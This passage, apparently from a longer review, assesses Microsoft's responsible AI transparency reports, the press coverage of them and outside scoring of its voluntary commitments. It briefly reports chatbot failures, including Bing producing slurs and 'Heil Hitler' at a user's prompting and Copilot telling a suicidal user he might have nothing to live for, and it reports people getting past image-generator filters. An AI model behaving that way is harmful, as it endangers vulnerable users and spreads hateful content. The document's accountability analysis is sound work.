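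Microsoft included the headcount among its key takeaways in 2024 but dropped it the following year. The community may well have kept growing, and in the 2025 edition Microsoft describes new and more specialised roles in each division. But a company that can drop a figure whenever it likes will find it easiest to drop those that no longer look good, and outsiders can't tell when it has done so.

The outcome measures had the least follow-up in later editions. Neither later edition repeats the Designer test or the Copilot Studio scores, and the GitHub Copilot figure in the 2026 edition predates that edition and measures something else. Some of this is excusable, because the products changed a lot in two years and a test written for an old version may not suit a new one. Microsoft had also promised case studies, which aren't expected to be the same every year. Still, it could have tested each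 new version of Designer with the NewsGuard prompts it already had, plus some new ones.

Instead, the later editions have new outcome measures for other products, some of them informative. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can process speech, inferred personal attributes such as personality or country of origin from people's voices in 27 percent of prompts. Instructing the model not to do so reduced this to 0.4 percent. As with Copilot Studio, Microsoft does not give the number of prompts, but it refers readers to the technical reports on the Phi models for more detail.

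The figures for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports, come from actual use. By the end of its public preview, radiologists accepted half of its drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. These rates are encouraging, but they don't measure accuracy, since a busy radiologist may accept a draft with a mistake in it. Microsoft itself names over-reliance as a common concern in its reviews of health products.

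The most useful new result came from outside the company. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, tested a range of language models on 24,000 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, none of which the models had been shown in advance. It gave Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE model a grade of "very good", the second-highest of five. Technical experts from Microsoft belong to the working group behind the test, but so do people from its competitors and several universities. A common test lets readers compare companies, and could let them compare results from year to year. In 2026 Microsoft describes helping to extend the test to more languages, but gives no new grade.

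The 2026 edition has a less helpful example. Reviewers looked through more than 2,000 pictures from the image generator MAI-Image-2, and Microsoft reports that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. It doesn't give the number, although someone must have counted them. Microsoft was more specific in 2024, when it gave percentages for Designer.

Microsoft did better on problems that people report after release. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Of those cases, 28 percent turned out not to be vulnerabilities, 21.3 percent involved the disclosure of information, and 13 percent, or roughly 80, involved harm from the AI itself. The total depends on how hard people look as well as on how the products behave, so a rise next year would not necessarily mean that the products had become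 less safe. But if Microsoft keeps the categories fixed, readers will be able to track product failures from year to year.

Microsoft has not given targets for such figures. The 2024 and 2025 editions both end with plans for the year ahead, but the plans contain no numbers. For Designer, a simple target could have been a maximum share of problematic images on a new set of NewsGuard prompts, with a date for the next test.

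## How outsiders judged the report and Microsoft's disclosures

When the report came out in May 2024, the press covered it mostly in short news articles. The more careful outside assessments concern Microsoft's disclosures in general. The most detailed, a scoring study from August 2025, cites the report for only one of Microsoft's thirty scores. Two one-year reviews of the White House commitments and a review of an election accord examined whether companies kept particular promises, so they are evidence about Microsoft rather than this report.

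### The press and the failures of Bing and Designer

Much of the coverage repeated Microsoft's figures with little comment. McKay's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report* put the training rate and the growth in staff at the top of a list of highlights. AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report* also repeated the figures, but remarked that the report "lauds the company's own efforts".

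Two outlets set the figures beside things that had gone wrong. One was The Verge, whose article Tecknowloggy's *Microsoft says it did a lot for responsible AI* (2024) reproduces. The other was Quartz, where Nguyen listed several failures. Between them they reported that:

- in February 2023, the new Bing chatbot confidently stated false facts, taught people ethnic slurs and, at one user's prompting, produced the words "Heil Hitler";
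- in October 2023, people used Bing's image generator to make pictures of Mario, Kirby and other popular characters flying planes at the Twin Towers;
- in January 2024, fake nude images of celebrities including Taylor Swift spread on X, reportedly from a group that shared pictures made with Designer;
- in March 2024, the Copilot chatbot told a user who had asked whether to end his life that he might have nothing to live for.

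Microsoft said that the user in the last case, a data scientist at Meta, had tried to manipulate the chatbot into giving a bad answer. He denied this. In the Swift case, Microsoft closed the loophole, and Nadella called the images "alarming and terrible". The link to Designer is the least certain detail, because The Verge and Neowin's *Microsoft releases its first annual AI transparency report* both qualify it with "reportedly".

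Microsoft describes no public incidents in the report, including these four, though it lists "incident response and learning programs" among the ways it finds risks. Bing appears mainly as an example of good practice, such as in the use of a system message that guides its chatbot to answer helpfully and cite sources. Two of the four incidents happened in 2023, so the reporting period doesn't explain why Microsoft left them all out.

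Readers would have learned more about the review process from a paragraph on each incident, covering which safeguard failed and how long the fix took, than they do from most of the case studies. Leaving the incidents out can be defended, because a detailed account of how people got around a filter could help others do the same, and because some of the users involved were trying to make the product misbehave. But Microsoft had already closed the Swift loophole, and it was willing to publish NewsGuard's deliberate attempts to make Designer fail.

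Neowin mentioned the Swift images when it introduced the NewsGuard case study, so a reader could easily mistake the study for Microsoft's response to them. NewsGuard's prompts were about false news stories, not sexual images of real people.

Crampton told The Verge by email that "Responsible AI has no finish line", so Microsoft would never consider its work under the voluntary commitments done. She added that the company had made strong progress since signing them. She and Smith use the same image in the report's foreword. It is a fair description of the work, because products and attacks keep changing. But there is still a yes-or-no answer to whether Microsoft has kept a given promise so far, such as having outside experts test a model before its release.

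The Verge also made mistakes in its coverage of the report. It wrote that Content Credentials put a watermark on a picture, but they attach a signed record to the file. It also listed third-party testing among the efforts Microsoft was expanding, although Microsoft had written only that it was building the capacity for such tests. Microsoft later lost a point in the scoring study because of that distinction.

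### Twenty-two points out of thirty

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

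Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73.3 percent. It came fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3), Anthropic (80.0) and Google (76.7). The mean was 53.3, and Apple came last with 13.3. Microsoft got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and for marking AI-generated content. It got two points out of three for protecting model weights, where most companies got none. It got two other points just for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

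Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing on yes-or-no questions will agree about half the time. If both scorers awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, the agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.5, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

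The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company, and Microsoft finished one point behind Google and two ahead of Amazon and Meta, so its exact rank doesn't mean much. The rank also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Some have seven indicators and others only two. If each commitment counts equally, Microsoft moves up to third with 74 percent and Google drops to fourth with 72. It is safer to say that Microsoft was in the leading group.

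These are the eight indicators it missed:

| Indicator | Scorers' reason | Companies that met it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | Microsoft was building capacity, but it was unclear whether outside experts had tested its models | 8 |
| Red teaming of all the listed risks | Its PyRIT tool does not cover models that act autonomously or copy themselves | 2 |
| Sharing information with government | No separate channel for information about Microsoft's own models | 2 |
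| Detecting insider threats | No description of such a programme for its Phi models or AI services | 2 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | Results for the Phi-4 model, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers | 5 |
| Reporting on societal risks | No relevant evidence | 7 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | A responsible AI council, but no evidence of an empowered team | 2 |
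| Helping citizens understand AI | Only a one-off series with Trevor Noah | 0 |

(The study is inconsistent about insider threats. Palantir has a point in the table of scores, but the text names Anthropic as the only company with one. Microsoft's score is the same either way.)

Five of these eight points went to hardly any company, but Microsoft was behind its closest peers on the other three. The other five companies in the top six all earned the point for the safety evaluations they reported, four earned the point for external red teaming, and four earned the point for societal risks. Microsoft has a partial excuse on safety evaluations, because Phi-4 belongs to its family of small models, and testing whether a model would help someone with weapons of mass destruction arguably matters more for larger ones. The excuse doesn't apply to societal risks such as bias, which small models can have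 too.

### Checking three of the misses

For external red teaming, the scorers cite the May 2024 transparency report as "Microsoft 2024f". They read it correctly. Microsoft was describing future testing when it wrote that it was "building external red teaming capacity" and that the tests "will cover" sensitive subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

The point was not very hard to earn. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got it for taking part in an organised event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The White House commitment calls for a specialised testing regime for major releases of new models. NewsGuard tested one application for one kind of harm, though Microsoft could argue that this was also external red teaming. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft describes its alliance with 18 universities as a way to expand research and understanding of priority risks. The alliance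 could lead to the tests the scorers were looking for, but it is not yet the same as a list of models that outsiders tested before release.

The score for insider threats is more doubtful and could reasonably have gone either way. The 2024 report mentions security monitoring "for both external and internal threats" in the environments where Microsoft deploys its most capable proprietary models. The scorers cite no document for this indicator, so it is unclear whether they considered that sentence. Anthropic got its point because one of its policies indicated that an insider risk programme existed. Microsoft's mention is weaker because it names no programme, and "internal threats" could include a compromised machine as well as a disloyal employee.

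Microsoft has a better case for the point on empowered teams. The criterion required a company to name a trust and safety team and give it enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Google got the point partly for building trust and safety assessments into its pre-launch checks. Microsoft's report describes senior experts who can set further requirements before launch, a Sensitive Uses team that issues required safeguards, and more than 200 people who work on responsible AI full-time. This looks similar to what earned Google its point. For this criterion, the scorers cite a 2023 blog post by Crampton instead of the report.

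"No relevant evidence" is too harsh, because there is evidence that these groups have resources and authority. A strict scorer could object that none of them is called a trust and safety team, and that Microsoft doesn't show they can stop a launch. With this point, Microsoft would tie with Google, and with the insider threat point too, it would tie with Anthropic. Other companies might also gain points if they were rescored, so this is not a reason to rank Microsoft higher.

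Only one of Microsoft's thirty scores, the one for external red teaming, cites the transparency report. Six others cite the update that Microsoft wrote for the UK AI Safety Summit in October 2023. The transparency report contains some of the same facts, including the access controls on models and the use of Content Credentials, so the researchers may just have found them in the UK document first. Still, it is a little awkward for Microsoft that people checking its promises cited the older document more often.

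### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, which can differ from what the companies did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. For example, Microsoft may share risk information with the government privately, and it may have good reasons not to publish how it monitors for insider threats. The researchers acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

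A point does not prove good conduct, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour seemed to contradict them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Microsoft's score of 73.3 percent therefore does not mean that it kept 73.3 percent of its promises.

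For indicators about a particular model, the scorers used each company's flagship, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4. Most of Microsoft's marks for public reporting therefore rest on the technical report and model card for Phi-4 and are weak evidence about the Copilots, which far more people use. Many of Microsoft's products run on models from OpenAI, which the study scored separately.

### Two checks after one year

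MIT Technology Review had already checked the commitments in July 2024, on their first anniversary. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, received answers from all except Inflection, and had outside researchers comment. It found progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, was one of the outside experts. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* quotes her assessment of the companies as a group. She saw "some good practices" in how they treated their own products, but judged them "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

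Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies for AI Lab Watch, as saying that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tests for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

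Wang and colleagues later denied Microsoft a point for the same gap. The two findings match, but they are weaker evidence than that suggests, because the scorers relied on PyRIT, Microsoft's public tool, and the company's red team can run tests that the tool doesn't include. Microsoft could easily have settled the matter, yet its passage on external testing mentions biosecurity and cybersecurity but not self-replication.

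Stein-Perlman also criticised the rewards that Google, Microsoft and Meta offer for reporting weaknesses, which he thought technically met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of 2024, gave Microsoft full marks on this commitment. The two judgements are compatible because the commitment is so vague that a company can meet it while excluding much of what an outside tester would want to report.

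Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development and use" without much of the follow-through. He complained in part that the public doesn't know what companies test for in red teaming or what they find. This applies to Microsoft's report, which gives almost no red-teaming results apart from NewsGuard's. But others Transformer interviewed thought the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

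### The election accord

The report also cites a February 2024 accord in which Microsoft and 19 other companies pledged to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Microsoft says in the report that it had since launched a website where candidates could report deepfakes and begun a private trial of tools that let campaigns attach Content Credentials to their material.

A year after the accord, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories, by then 27, had reported about the accord's eight commitments. The companies had been given three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request in December from the Brennan Center, a US policy institute. Most companies answered the senator, but fewer than half responded to each of the other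 two requests. Microsoft was one of six that responded to all three, and it was among the large companies that reported progress on several commitments.

Microsoft deserves credit for answering a question that others ignored. But the Brennan Center accepted every company's claims without verifying them. Its best rating was "commitment met per self-report". The accord had no agreed measures and no provision for outside audits, so the companies chose what to report and in how much detail. The reviewers suggested that signatories to future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors.

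### Reports that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the White House commitments. They recommend that future commitments set a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, which would help in Microsoft's case because it trains some models itself and builds many products on OpenAI's. The White House did this to some extent in 2024, when its separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Microsoft and Meta different obligations.

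The researchers' third recommendation is that the public should be able to verify what companies did. For example, each company could publish a report six months after making its commitments, listing the actions it took on each one. The researchers especially want to know whether companies changed anything or just described what they would have done anyway. Microsoft's annual report does not list the company's actions by commitment.

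The researchers' model is an Anthropic web page that lists every voluntary commitment the company has made and the actions it has taken on each, and shows where sets of commitments overlap. They treat the page as a clear statement of how Anthropic thinks it has kept its commitments, not as proof that it has.

Other companies have also published company-wide accounts of their progress on responsible AI. The study's sources include Google's page on the White House commitments, Google's 2023 progress update on its own AI principles, and updates from Amazon and Salesforce. Google's total score was only one point higher than Microsoft's. Google got points that Microsoft missed for external red teaming, safety evaluations, societal risks and empowered teams. Microsoft got points that Google missed for securing model weights, offering rewards for finding weaknesses and publishing the results of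 adversarial tests.

Linking actions to promises lets outsiders find mistakes. Wang and colleagues could dispute claims by Meta and Salesforce because both companies had said which action was supposed to satisfy which promise. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models, but the researchers rejected this because they required companies to share information beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.
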